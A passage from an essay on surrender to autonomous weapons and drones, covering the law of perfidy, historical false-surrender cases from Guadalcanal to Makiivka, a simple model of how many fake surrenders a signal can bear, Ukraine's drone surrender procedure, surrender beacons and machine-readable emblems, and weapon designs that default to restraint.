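A better argument for machines is that they need not protect themselves. A soldier who spares an armed man by mistake may be killed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Trabucco and Heller cite, argues that a machine with no instinct for self-preservation can keep gathering information even if the enemy may destroy it. This lowers s, the harm from sparing an active fighter, as long as the fighter does not threaten anyone else. If s fell to a tenth of its value in the earlier example, the threshold for holding fire would drop from about 5 percent to 0.5 percent.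 A machine that saw no better than a soldier could then miss fewer surrenders, but only if its owner was willing to lose some machines.

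## False surrender and feigned injury

An attacker who holds fire whenever there is at least a 5 percent chance of surrender will spare many people who are still fighting, and some of them may be pretending to give up. The more readily he accepts signs of surrender, the more an enemy can gain by faking them. Fake surrenders often harm other soldiers, who later surrender honestly to someone who no longer believes the signal.

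### Perfidy and lawful deception

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an adversary to believe that the law of war protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that belief. The article's examples include feigning surrender and feigning incapacitation by wounds or sickness. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* describes a fighter who pretends to be wounded and then kills the person who comes to help him.

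Most deception in war is lawful. Article 37 expressly allows camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. False surrender is different because it deceives a soldier who is obeying the law, whereas a commander who shells a dummy tank has made a military mistake.

Soldiers may also lawfully stop firing to avoid being attacked. Sparrow imagines autonomous weapons that attack only people who are firing, and expects enemy troops to stop shooting whenever one comes within range. This is not perfidy, because the troops only hope that a stronger enemy will overlook them. By the same reasoning, a man who lies among the dead to save his life commits no perfidy unless he means to attack those who spare him. The textbook chapter *Ruses and Perfidy* goes further and says that feigning a wound is not perfidy at all. This is hard to reconcile with Article 37, which lists feigned incapacitation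 as an example of perfidy.

The prohibition also depends on the result. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues that present law does not prohibit some abuses of protection. On the wording of Article 37, a fake surrender that leads to no death, injury or capture is one of them. Article 38 partly fills the gap by forbidding deliberate misuse of the flag of truce even when no one is hurt, but it does not mention raised hands. The United States reads the rule more narrowly. According to its Law of War Manual, quoted in CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, it may be lawful to invite an enemy's trust to capture him.

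If soldiers raise their hands to an uncrewed drone, wait for it to turn away and then shoot it down, they have destroyed a machine but have not killed, injured or captured anyone. Sparrow calls deceiving an autonomous weapon in this way illegal, but on the wording of Article 37 that seems true only if the deception later leads to a person being killed, injured or captured.

### The Pacific war

On 21 August 1942, US Marines on Guadalcanal destroyed a Japanese force that had attacked them across a river mouth. Their commander, Major General Alexander Vandegrift, wrote afterwards that wounded Japanese soldiers had waited for Americans to examine them, then set off grenades that killed themselves and the Americans. Marines began shooting bodies before approaching them.

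Many Marines also believed that a false white flag had lured the Goettge patrol into a trap little more than a week earlier. Nobody ever established this, but the belief hardened attitudes to prisoners.

Feigning was only one reason why so few Japanese soldiers became prisoners. Their army treated capture as a disgrace, and many fought to the death or killed themselves. Some Americans killed prisoners out of hatred or revenge, and Japanese soldiers had less reason to surrender because they expected to be killed if they did. The Pacific war shows that mistrust on each side can increase mistrust on the other, but nobody can now separate these causes well enough to tell how much of it came from feigned surrenders and injuries.

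The damage was not permanent. American commanders pressed their troops to take prisoners for the information they could give. On Okinawa in 1945, several thousand soldiers fighting for Japan surrendered.

### Khafji, 1991

Iraqi tanks entered the Saudi town of Khafji in January 1991 with their turrets facing backwards, and turned their guns forward only when the fighting began. Some journalists took this for a fake surrender. The U.S. Department of Defense's 1992 *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* rejects that reading because a reversed turret is not in itself a recognised sign of surrender.

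Coalition ground forces had orders at the time to fire only if they saw clear signs of hostile intent or a hostile act. A tank with its gun pointing backwards showed neither, so the tanks may have benefited from the Coalition's restraint without claiming any protection. The department attributed this to confusion rather than perfidy.

The report identifies two acts of perfidy in the same war. In one, Iraqi soldiers waved a white flag and laid down their weapons. When a Saudi patrol came forward, Iraqis hidden in buildings on both sides of the street opened fire. In the other, during the same battle, an Iraqi officer walked towards Coalition troops with his hands up, drew a pistol from his boot and fired. He died in the fighting that followed.

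The officer's case is clear because the same man gave the signal and betrayed it. The ambush of the Saudi patrol is less clear because, as at Goose Green, the men with the flag and the men who fired were different people. The hidden positions on both sides of the street make a plan more likely, but the report does not say how investigators established that there was one.

### Nasiriyah, 2003, and Falluja, 2004

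On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, US Marines fought for the bridges at Nasiriyah. American commanders said that Iraqis there pretended to surrender and then opened fire. Jasutis and colleagues also write that Iraqis, some in civilian clothes, faked surrender in at least two ambushes that killed Marines during the war.

The number of deaths the deception caused is uncertain. Eighteen Marines died at Nasiriyah that day. American A-10 aircraft mistakenly attacked one of the Marine companies, and a military investigation could not establish whether enemy or friendly fire killed ten of the eighteen.

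Fear of feigning was central to an incident in Falluja on 13 November 2004, when a Marine shot a wounded and apparently unarmed Iraqi lying in a mosque. Kevin Sites, a television journalist, filmed the shooting, and on the recording a Marine says the man is pretending to be dead. Sites reported that other Marines had fought in the mosque the day before and had left wounded men there to be collected.

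Marines in Falluja had faced insurgents who feigned death, and bodies rigged with explosives. In May 2005, the Marine Corps decided not to court-martial the Marine who shot the wounded man, accepting that he had acted in self-defence. That decision concerned what the Marine could reasonably have believed, and it does not show that the wounded man was a threat. Even if the wounded man was pretending to be dead, he may have done so out of fear, and he could still have been too badly hurt to defend himself.

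By then the war in Iraq was no longer a conflict between states, the only kind to which Article 37 applies. Jackson's *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts* gives luring an enemy with a white flag and feigning wounds as examples of perfidy, and discusses how the prohibition applies to wars such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan.

### Makiivka, 2022

In November 2022, videos appeared online of Russian soldiers surrendering to Ukrainian troops at a farmhouse in Makiivka, in eastern Ukraine. The United Nations' *Treatment of Prisoners of War and Persons Hors de Combat* (2023) describes at least eleven Russians who come out of a basement, put down their weapons and lie down in front of three or more Ukrainians. The last man out opens fire, and the sound of shooting follows. A later drone video shows what appears to be the same group dead, seemingly in the positions in which they had lain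 down.

Russia called the killings the murder of prisoners. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, pointed out that a statement from Russia's lower house of parliament did not mention the man who came out shooting. Ukrainian prosecutors classified the incident as perfidy by the Russians, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, which puts the Russian death toll at twelve or more.

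According to the Ukrainian account in Militarnyi's *In Makiyivka, the Russians pretended to surrender and opened fire*, the surrendering men had not warned their captors about an armed comrade behind the house. The Ukrainians thought the whole surrender was fake and fired without waiting for another attack.

Whether the last man committed perfidy does not determine whether the Ukrainians could lawfully shoot the men on the ground. If he had never offered to surrender, he may have just gone on fighting, as some of the Argentines may have done at Goose Green. That would then be perfidy only if the others' surrender was a trick in which he took part. Their silence about him is weak evidence of a plan, because they may have been frightened or may have thought he was about to follow them out.

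Jasutis and colleagues say that captors commit no crime if they accidentally shoot other prisoners while using the force reasonably necessary against an immediate threat. That could cover men hit in a burst of fire aimed at the gunman, but not shots aimed at men lying face down after he was dead. The footage, which The New York Times verified, does not show which happened. The Moscow Times' *Visual Investigation Details Captive Russian Troops’ Deaths By Shooting* (2022) reports that the soldier's video cuts off at about the decisive moment, and that experts disagreed over whether it showed a war crime or self-defence.

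The United Nations found the videos highly likely to be authentic and said that the killing, "if deliberate, would constitute a war crime". It also reported that Ukraine had opened investigations into five episodes of alleged killings of Russian prisoners, with 22 victims, but that none had reached a court by March 2023.

### What followed for honest surrenders

The record is mixed on how perfidy affects later surrenders, although lawyers often cite this effect to defend the ban. Watts, for example, writes in *Law-of-War Perfidy* that even one instance can permanently damage the possibility of humane dealings between enemies.

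The Gulf War is the best evidence that an army can withstand a few false surrenders. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the incidents at Khafji made Coalition troops more cautious during the ground offensive but had no major effect on operations, and Iraq does not appear to have had a central policy of perfidy. Coalition forces went on to take tens of thousands of prisoners. The department adds that treating prisoners well probably encouraged more Iraqis to surrender.

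Jasutis and colleagues report that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American soldiers became "far more likely to shoot" Iraqis who did not behave correctly while surrendering. This is plausible, but their source is a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, dated 26 March 2003. That was less than a week into the invasion, so the commentary can reflect an early impression at most.

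The Sri Lankan example comes from the same commentary. In February 2001, the Sri Lankan army reported killing many Tamil Tiger rebels and capturing very few. The head of the army said the Tigers often hid suicide bombers among people who were surrendering, so few of his soldiers would risk taking a prisoner. He may have been right about the bombers, but he was also explaining casualty figures that would otherwise suggest his troops were refusing quarter.

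Armies have a motive to exaggerate the enemy's perfidy, and rumour exaggerates it further. Soldiers and journalists described the reversed turrets at Khafji and the white flag on Guadalcanal as tricks, though the evidence was thin. A soldier who wrongly believes that the enemy fakes surrender will respond to the next surrender in the same way as a soldier who has seen a fake one.

### How many fakes a signal can survive

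A small model shows when the signal stops being credible. Let g be the number of honest surrenders that an attacker meets over some period, and f the number of fakes that look just like them. The chance that any one of these signals is honest is g / (g + f). If the attacker holds fire whenever the chance of a real surrender is at least t, he will keep respecting the signal while

g / (g + f) ≥ t, which rearranges to f / g ≤ (1 − t) / t.

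The threshold derived earlier from the severity of the two errors is t = s / (s + k), which simplifies the right-hand side to k / s. If the attacker thinks attacking someone who has surrendered is n times as bad as sparing someone who has not, he therefore tolerates up to n fakes per honest surrender.

| How much worse it is to attack a surrendered person (k / s) | Threshold for holding fire | Fakes tolerated per honest surrender |
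|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 1 |
| 20 times | 4.8% (1/21) | 20 |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 100 |
| 200 times | 0.5% | 200 |

The last row covers the machine that does not need to protect itself, for which the loss from sparing a fighter is a tenth of that in the second row. Its tolerance for false surrenders is humane, but an enemy who knows about it can fake 200 surrenders for each real one before the machine should stop honoring them. If faking has no downside for the enemy, little keeps the ratio below that limit. Above it, a machine following the rule would fire on honest and false signals alike.

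The limit can also change, because walking up to a man with a hidden grenade is more dangerous than letting a man slip away. If ambushes make a fake surrender five times as harmful as sparing an ordinary fighter, the tolerance in the second row falls from 20 fakes per real surrender to 4. Suppose an attacker then meets 10 honest surrenders and 40 fakes, which is just within the limit. If fear of being shot persuades half the honest soldiers to fight on, the ratio rises to eight fakes per real surrender, and the signal is no longer credible even though the enemy fakes it no more often than before.

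These ratios explain how trust breaks down, but they do not give permission to shoot. Article 41 protects each person separately, and one person's deception is not a hostile act by another. Sparrow accepts that an attacker may sometimes fire on people who are signalling surrender, if it is reasonable to conclude that they do not mean to honour it. Seeing a man reach for a pistol would meet that test, but knowing that other soldiers in his army have cheated should not, because a few dishonest soldiers could then deprive the whole army of the right to surrender.

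### Making a fake surrender costly

Captors can do much to make a fake surrender less useful. Jasutis and colleagues advise them to keep their guns trained on the people surrendering, who should put down their weapons before coming closer and then walk slowly. The captors then restrain them and search them for hidden weapons. In the model, these steps reduce s, because a man who is still fighting can do less harm to someone who has stayed at a distance and kept him covered.

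Precautions can also discourage surrender. Jasutis and colleagues warn against blindfolding or hooding prisoners, who may think they are about to be executed and start to fight, or shout to their comrades not to give up.

A demand can separate honest from false surrenders if one group is much more likely to comply. In Mosul in 2017, according to Jasutis and colleagues, Islamic State fighters feigned surrender to carry out a mass suicide attack. Iraqi forces told them to come forward in small groups, and they refused. Fighters who meant to surrender would have lost little by agreeing, but the attack depended on everyone arriving together.

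The model can include such a test. If honest people pass it with probability h and fakers with probability m, the number of fakes that the attacker can tolerate among those who pass rises to

f / g ≤ (k / s) × (h / m).

If attacking someone who honestly surrenders is 20 times as bad as sparing a faker, accepting every surrender is the better policy until there are more than 20 fakes for each honest one. If the agent accepted only people who passed a test that 90 percent of honest people and 10 percent of fakers pass, that limit would rise to 180.

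Failing the test proves much less than passing it, because people can fail for innocent reasons, such as being deaf, badly hurt or unable to understand the language. If honest and false surrenders are equally common, one in ten of the people who fail is honest. That is about twice the 1/21 threshold, so the attacker should still hold fire if he can.

A case in the United Nations report shows the danger of requiring a spoken surrender, which an unconscious person cannot give. In March 2022, in the Luhansk region, Ukrainian troops surrounded fighters from Russian-affiliated armed groups who were lying on the ground after an artillery attack, some of them possibly dead or injured. The troops told them to say explicitly that they surrendered, and only a few did. The survivors then heard several shots, and a Ukrainian soldier saying that "they would suffer more otherwise". His words suggest he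 thought the men were badly wounded, not that he suspected a trick.

Officers and outside observers can also help make surrender safer. The United Nations interviewed 203 Ukrainian prisoners after their release. Of these, 136 had been captured after the two sides negotiated their surrender, and the UN documented no significant violations during those captures. Senior officers attended the surrenders of large groups, and international observers attended on one occasion. The UN could interview only survivors, so its findings cannot show that nobody died in a negotiated surrender, but they suggest that surrender is safer when commanders agree the terms and are present to enforce them.

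### Evidence and punishment

Punishment could deter feigned surrender and injury without endangering honest soldiers, because it falls on the person who cheated. Early military codes prescribed summary death for some forms of treachery, according to Watts. Today, perfidy that kills or wounds an enemy can be a war crime under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, and the commentary collected by the Case Matrix Network lists feigned surrender as an example. Perfidy that leads only to capture violates Article 37 but does not meet the definition of that crime.

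*Ruses and Perfidy* notes that perfidy has been a codified war crime since 1907 but that courts have seldom tried anyone for it. Jasutis and colleagues warn of long prison sentences for perfidy, but the trial they cite, which also produced the Rendulic rule, mainly concerned reprisal killings and the execution of Italian troops who had surrendered.

Someone who opens fire on his captors at close range is also likely to die on the spot, as the officer at Khafji did, so the threat of prison adds little deterrence. The threat of trial probably matters more to commanders who plan false surrenders and expect to survive them. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) proposes making the attempt itself a crime, which would also cover people whose deception failed or whose only victim was a machine.

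Sparrow suggests that an autonomous weapon could record or transmit what it sees so that people can later recognise perfidy and prosecute it. Transmitting is safer, since a recording kept on board may be lost if the enemy destroys the weapon. Makiivka shows that the recording should also be continuous. At least four videos of the incident exist, but the few seconds that would settle the dispute are missing. An unbroken recording would have either cleared the Ukrainians of a false accusation or provided evidence against those who killed the Russians.

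Reprisals against other prisoners are no substitute for trying the person who faked surrender. They are unlawful, make honest surrender more dangerous, and do not punish the person who cheated, who may be dead or far away. The National's *UN video of Ukrainians executing Russian POWs highly likely to be authentic* (2022) reports that after Makiivka, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged both sides to give clear orders against retaliation.

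### Machines that cannot take prisoners

A man who surrenders to soldiers normally loses his weapon and his freedom. If he was pretending, he must attack armed captors at close range or spend the war in a camp, so most false surrenders are dangerous for the person who tries them.

Soldiers who pretend to surrender to a drone that cannot take prisoners do not risk being captured by it. Sparrow points out that they could signal surrender whenever the drone threatened them, return to the fight once it had moved on, and do the same the next day. Suppose a unit does this so often that only one of every 30 signals is sincere. The chance that a given signal is sincere is then about 3 percent, below the 1/21 threshold, so a drone that followed the formula would attack even soldiers who were sincerely surrendering.

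A drone might notice that soldiers who had signalled surrender resumed firing as soon as it broke off its attack. Sparrow accepts that a machine could recognise this as perfidy. But to attack the same unit when it next signalled surrender, the machine would have to be very confident that it had read the first signal correctly and that the soldiers had the same intention this time. Soldiers who were bluffing one day may be ready to give up the next because they have run out of water.

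Some people who surrender to a machine and later fight again may have surrendered sincerely. Sparrow thinks they may lawfully take up arms again after a reasonable time if no troops are near enough to take them prisoner. The law already tolerates something similar with human captors. Jasutis and colleagues describe four guards whose commander calls them back to the battle, leaving 60 prisoners unguarded in a building. The guards must not harm the prisoners, even though the prisoners could well rejoin the enemy.

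Sparrow worries that armies will respond by treating every surrender to a machine as fake, which he says would be disastrous. It would leave soldiers facing such weapons with no way to save their lives and punish them for a defect in the machine. He rejects the idea of avoiding the problem by ruling that nobody can surrender to a machine that is unable to accept surrender. He notes that if this were true, sending such weapons to hunt over a wide area would come close to denying quarter.

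A better answer is to make surrender to a machine carry some of the same consequences as surrender to soldiers, such as being disarmed and guarded. The drone could stay overhead, or hand the watch to another, until troops arrive or the people below have left their weapons behind and moved well away from them. Soldiers gain less from faking surrender if they must stand unarmed in the open for an hour than if they need only raise their hands for a minute. This ties up drones and will not always be possible. But an army that chooses to send a weapon that cannot take prisoners saves the resources needed to guard them, and it is fair to ask it to use some of those resources to keep watch.

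## Signals and procedures for surrendering to machines

Ukraine already uses drones to watch over people who have surrendered, under a procedure it published in December 2022. The Ukrainian army tells surrendering soldiers in advance which signal to give, and the drone's operator replies, so the procedure does not rely on a camera that can interpret whatever a frightened soldier does.

### Ukraine's procedure for surrendering to a drone

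In November 2022, the Ukrainian military released footage of a Russian soldier who threw down his weapon, raised his hands and followed a drone to troops of the 54th Mechanized Brigade. Petro Yatsenko, a spokesman for Ukraine's prisoner-of-war headquarters, says in Deccan Herald's *Surrender to a drone* that the surrender was unplanned, but its success persuaded the army to expand on the idea.

The General Staff then released a video in Russian. Balachuk (2022), in *Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones*, lists most of the steps, and Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) adds the drone's reply:

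1. The soldier contacts a project called "I Want to Live", which gives him instructions and, if necessary, the coordinates of a starting point.
2. He goes there at the agreed time. He has to be punctual because a quadcopter can stay in the air only briefly.
3. When he sees the drone, he keeps it in view and raises his hands.
4. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge the signal.
5. The drone flies off in a clear direction at walking pace, and he follows it until he meets Ukrainian soldiers.

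If the battery runs low, the drone returns to base, and the soldier stays where he is until another arrives.

These steps leave out what he should do with his weapon. The man in the November footage threw his away. Dovidka.info's *How a Russian Soldier Can Surrender* instead advises Ukrainians from occupied territory who have to serve in the Russian army to remove the magazine, hang the weapon over the left shoulder with the barrel down, show empty hands and raise a white cloth. A human observer could see that a rifle carried this way is hard to use quickly, but software that only checks whether a weapon is present would classify the soldier as armed.

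David Wallace and Shane Reeves, two American generals who have taught law at West Point, explain in *The “I Want to Live” Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender* (Articles of War, 2023) that contacting the project does not protect a soldier. If he arranges to surrender and then rejoins his unit, he remains a lawful target. In their view, he clearly expresses his intention to surrender when he meets the drone, puts down his weapon and follows it, and from then on he is hors de combat.

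The appointment still helps both sides. A man with raised hands is much more likely to be surrendering if he is at the agreed place and time than if a drone finds him by chance. The soldier also has some reason to think the quadcopter above him is Ukrainian.

The procedure is weakest when the drone has to leave. The soldier has surrendered, but for a while nobody is watching him, and a crew from another unit might see only a lone enemy in a field. In their Articles of War analysis of the drone procedure, William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte raise a similar problem about prisoners who have to take a long route to Ukrainian lines, asking how the operator's unit would tell other friendly forces that these people have surrendered. The published steps do not answer this. The soldier can raise his hands again when the next drone appears, but its crew would be much less likely to make a mistake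 if the first crew had passed on his position and status.

Soldiers also have to know the procedure before they need it. Ukraine has fired rockets that each scatter 1,500 leaflets, and has given electronic cards with instructions to the prisoners it exchanges, in case Russia sends them back to the front. Meduza's *Ukrainian psyop radio mixes Russian rock with instructions on how to surrender* (2026) describes a network of transmitters whose programmes sound like local radio but include surrender instructions between the songs and news.

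### Surrenders in 2025 and 2026

In December 2022, Yatsenko would say only that "more than a handful" of Russians had surrendered to drones. Baumann-Rüster (2026), in *Neue Demütigung für Wladimir Putin*, reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said about 100 did so during the winter of 2025–26. Both figures come from the Ukrainian side. A Ukrainian drone operator quoted in the article says the camera shows Russian soldiers' faces and their breathing, so at least in his unit a person was watching closely.

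Some of these drones now carry loudspeakers. In July 2026, three Russians near Pokrovsk followed one, flown by a human pilot, to Ukrainian positions after a two-day operation, according to *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026) from the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал. The broadcaster also reports, in *Кричали так, что было слышно далеко* (2026), that Ukrainian soldiers used a ground robot as one part of a coordinated operation to take Russian prisoners in the winter of 2026.

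Russian state media describe similar methods. РИА Новости's *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026) reports that a drone led a trapped Ukrainian soldier to Russian lines. In Российская газета's *Дроны ВС РФ сбрасывают радиостанции желающим сдаться солдатам ВСУ* (2026), the commander of a drone platoon says his unit has dropped radios to Ukrainians who had laid down their arms, so that they could talk to the Russians escorting them. With a radio, someone surrendering can ask a question or explain that he is hurt, which he cannot do by raising his hands.

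The Ukrainian army reported a much larger number of prisoners in September 2026, when it said it had captured more than 250 Russians in the third phase of Operation Vivaldi, an offensive in the Donbas. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) report in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* that the corps commander said his forces dropped robots with heavy guns more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines in one assault during the offensive. Operators controlled the robots from distant command centres.

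The prisoners seem to have surrendered to people. A Ukrainian video shows them walking through a forest under guard, although CNN could not verify the video or the claims about the surrender. The corps's chief of staff, Petro Horbatenko, says in NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026) that they were surrounded and starving, and came out in an organised way with their officers. The figure therefore doesn't show that 250 people surrendered to machines.

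In the accounts that identify who was in control, people flew the drones, operated the robots or guarded the prisoners. None describes a machine that recognised a surrender and decided on its own to hold fire. These accounts show that soldiers will surrender through a machine, but provide no evidence of how well software would do the operator's job.

### Whether a machine can accept a surrender

There may soon be fewer people nearby to take prisoners. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that in some Ukrainian sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Ukraine had carried out this attack by early November 2026. Russian drones defeated the robots. If a defender had wanted to surrender, no Ukrainian soldier would have been there to search him or lead him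 away.

Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte conclude that people can surrender to Ukraine's drones, though they would judge each case on its circumstances. They compare the drone's operator to an infantryman who goes out alone to meet a group of Russians and escorts them back. Few people would doubt that the Russians had surrendered once they followed his directions. The Apache crew's lawyer, however, advised in 2007 that ground troops could never surrender to an aircraft. Under that rule, a soldier who follows a drone would not have surrendered until he reached troops on the ground.

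They add that the drone does not have to be armed, since soldiers can surrender to an unarmed medic. An unarmed drone may be unable to stop a prisoner from escaping, but they treat that as separate from whether he has surrendered.

The timing matters because a soldier becomes a prisoner of war once he has fallen into the enemy's power, and his captors must then protect, feed and clothe him and give him medical care. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask whether Ukraine would have to drop shelter or supplies to prisoners who could not move for a long time, or send medics to injured ones. A drone's operator can arrange such help but may not be able to deliver it.

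Their argument relies on a human operator who sees the soldier, replies and gives directions. Without an operator, it helps to separate "acceptance" into three tasks. The first is holding fire, which does not require a captor under Article 41. The second is leading the soldier along a route at walking pace, which software could do. The third is caring for him. A small drone cannot treat a wound or provide a place to sleep, so people, or much more capable machines, have to take over.

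An autonomous drone could therefore plausibly bring a soldier into the power of the state that sent it, if that state had arranged for someone to receive him. If it had not, the drone would still have to hold fire. A commander who sends machines beyond the reach of his troops should decide before launch who will collect anyone who surrenders, and what the machines should tell them until help arrives.

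### Surrender beacons

A machine still has to detect and interpret raised hands. Sparrow considers replacing the gesture with a beacon, carried by every military unit, that could transmit an internationally agreed surrender signal on an agreed frequency. Autonomous weapons would spare anyone who switched one on. Smoke and darkness would not hide the signal, and software could read it without interpreting a gesture.

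Sparrow thinks aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles could plausibly carry beacons, which would also help their crews surrender to human opponents. He finds it harder to imagine every infantry unit having one, let alone every soldier. He considers it "wildly implausible" that irregular militias and insurgents would have the resources to equip their members with them.

Beacons spare a weapon from having to recognise raised hands and white flags only if those signals no longer count, and in that case a soldier whose beacon is lost or broken cannot surrender to a machine at all. Sparrow says that accepting only beacons would be disastrous for such soldiers, but he regards the policy as open to debate. The ban on denying quarter suggests that it would be wrong to deploy a weapon that might attack people who were plainly surrendering. But no policy can guarantee that every signal gets through,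 so one might argue that designers do enough if their weapons do not attack people using beacons that all sides have agreed to carry.

The argument for the designers is weak under present law, which lets a soldier surrender by any clear means. Two armies could agree to carry beacons, but a soldier should not lose his protection because his beacon's battery is flat. A beacon would be more useful as an additional signal. A weapon that detects one should stop attacking, but it should still look for other signs of surrender when it detects none.

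A radio beacon that an enemy drone could detect might also alert the soldier's own commanders before he had left his trench, and they may try to stop him. Sparrow does not discuss this danger. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine* (2025) reports the Ukrainian military's account of a Russian drone operator who killed a fellow soldier who was trying to surrender in October 2025. Horbatenko also told NV that Russian forces try to kill their own men when they see them giving up. Both accounts are claims by the opposing army.

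The Human Flag Association's *HF SIGNAL 01* (2025) proposes another signal that armed drones could recognise. It is a private initiative, and no state appears to have adopted it.

### Emblems that machines can read

Hospitals and ambulances have a related problem, because a weapon may not be able to detect a painted red cross. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes the SMArt 155, an artillery munition that searches an area with a radius of about 150 metres. It attacks without human confirmation if an object meets two of three criteria: shape, material and temperature. Armies sometimes use the same type of vehicle to carry troops and casualties, so an armoured ambulance might meet all three criteria even with a red cross painted on it.

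They propose an emblem that combines signals for several kinds of sensor. The earlier version of their proposal, *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, explains how a weapon could check a hospital:

1. A transmitter at the hospital sends out a radar signal.
2. The weapon receives it and uses its own GPS position to work out where it came from.
3. It asks a database whether a protected site is registered at that location.
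4. If so, it sends a radio query to the hospital, where an RFID tag replies. RFID is the technology in many building-access cards.
5. Once it receives the reply, it stops the attack and leaves the protected area.

The checks limit misuse because an army that copied the hospital's signal and transmitted it from a tank would be sending from an unregistered location, and authentication would make the reply harder to forge. But the position check would not catch a tank parked beside the hospital, and jamming could cut the weapon's link to the database. If the weapon cannot reach the database or the result is unclear, a human could decide.

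A verified location also doesn't help if the attacker ignores it or never receives it. As Hinck and colleagues note, American air strikes hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 even though its GPS position had been shared to protect it. The attack killed 42 people.

Surrender is harder to mark in this way. A hospital can register its location because it stays in one place and its status doesn't change from day to day, but nobody can list in advance where and when a soldier will give up. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* therefore suggests putting an RFID tag on every hand-held weapon. An autonomous weapon would then spare any unit without a tag.

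The tags would fail more safely than Sparrow's beacons, because a broken tag would spare someone who was still fighting, while a broken beacon could get a surrendering soldier killed. But soldiers could protect themselves by removing their tags, and a tag that enemy weapons could read would help the enemy find them. States are unlikely to agree to the plan because every manufacturer would have to fit tags and every army would have to add them to its existing weapons.

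The ICRC's digital emblem would instead mark the computers and networks of hospitals and relief organisations so that military hackers could recognise and avoid them. In a design from ETH Zurich, a protected system publishes a digitally signed statement of its status, and a state or another authority vouches for the key that signed it. An attacker can verify the signatures without revealing that he is planning an attack. The signatures make forgery difficult, but they cannot stop a dishonest authority from vouching for a military system.

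The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a working group on digital emblems in 2025. A technical standard would leave the emblem's legal status for states to decide. The cross-frequency emblem is still a research proposal. Additional Protocol I already allows medical units to identify themselves by light, radio and electronic signals, so a machine-readable emblem for hospitals would have a legal basis to build on, but no equivalent system exists for surrender.

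### Acknowledging the signal

When the operator moves the drone up and down, the soldier learns that someone has seen his signal. The Iraqis who waved at the Pioneer drone in 1991 apparently got no such reply, and the log records none to the two men near Baghdad in 2007.

A soldier who expects an acknowledgement can tell that something has gone wrong if none arrives. He can then try again, use a more visible signal or stay under cover.

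Suppose a machine recognises 80 percent of the signals it is shown. A soldier who signals once has a 20 percent chance of being missed. If he keeps signalling until he gets a reply, the chance that the machine misses his first three attempts is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, assuming the failures are independent. But if smoke is hiding him, the same gesture will probably fail again, so he would do better to move or try a different signal.

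The reply must also mean that the danger has passed. If a drone acknowledges raised hands before its weapon has been disabled, or while another drone is still attacking, the soldier may leave cover and be killed. At Shejaiya, the battalion commander called the surviving hostage out before all of his soldiers had heard the order to hold fire. The reply should therefore come only after confirmation that everyone who could fire has stopped.

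The same applies when an owner tells a software agent to stop making payments. If the agent replies only "message received", the owner doesn't know whether a payment already in progress will go through. A more useful reply would confirm which payments the agent has stopped and list any it can no longer cancel.

Acknowledging surrender cannot help an unconscious person, so a machine still has to check for incapacitation even if it responds to every soldier who raises his hands.

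## Designs that hold back unless permission is confirmed

Even with good sensors and well-known signals, a machine will sometimes be unable to tell whether it still has permission to attack, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it should do in that case. Under a *default to restraint*, the machine does not attack until it can confirm the permission. The alternative is to carry on until evidence appears that the permission has ended.

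### Mines, access rules and leases

Naval law adopted a form of this default in 1907, when states meeting at The Hague banned drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. The convention also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. The ICRC regards contact mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons and cites the convention as a precedent. Such mines cannot distinguish a warship from a ferry, so the rules rely on events that a simple mechanism can detect, such as a broken cable or the passing of an hour.

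A 1996 protocol on landmines added limits on failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Most states decided that this was not enough, and in 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

Computer security has a similar principle called *fail-safe defaults*, under which a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended it in 1975, reasoning that an error in a list of permissions usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions lets an intruder in. The second kind of error may go unnoticed, as missed surrenders do.

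A *lease* adds a time limit. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A lease lets a computer rely on its copy for a fixed period, such as ten seconds, during which the server will not change the file without the computer's approval. If the computer crashes or the network fails, the server only has to wait for the lease to run out. Their clocks must roughly agree, since a computer with a slow clock would use its copy for too long.

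A commander could give a weapon a ten-minute lease and renew it by radio. If an order to stop never arrived, the weapon would still stop when the lease expired. This guards well against a lost withdrawal by notice, but it is less help in detecting a lapse condition. A soldier can surrender one second after the commander renews the lease, and the commander may not know. To protect that soldier, each renewal has to depend on a new observation of him.

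### How quickly a permission goes stale

Suppose an attacker has just confirmed that an enemy is still fighting, and that enemies in this situation surrender or become incapacitated at a rate r. After a delay t, the chance that the permission to attack this person has lapsed is

P = 1 − exp(−rt)

We can derive this by dividing the delay into many short moments. The chance of no change in each moment is slightly below one, and multiplying these chances together gives exp(−rt). The table uses three invented rates.

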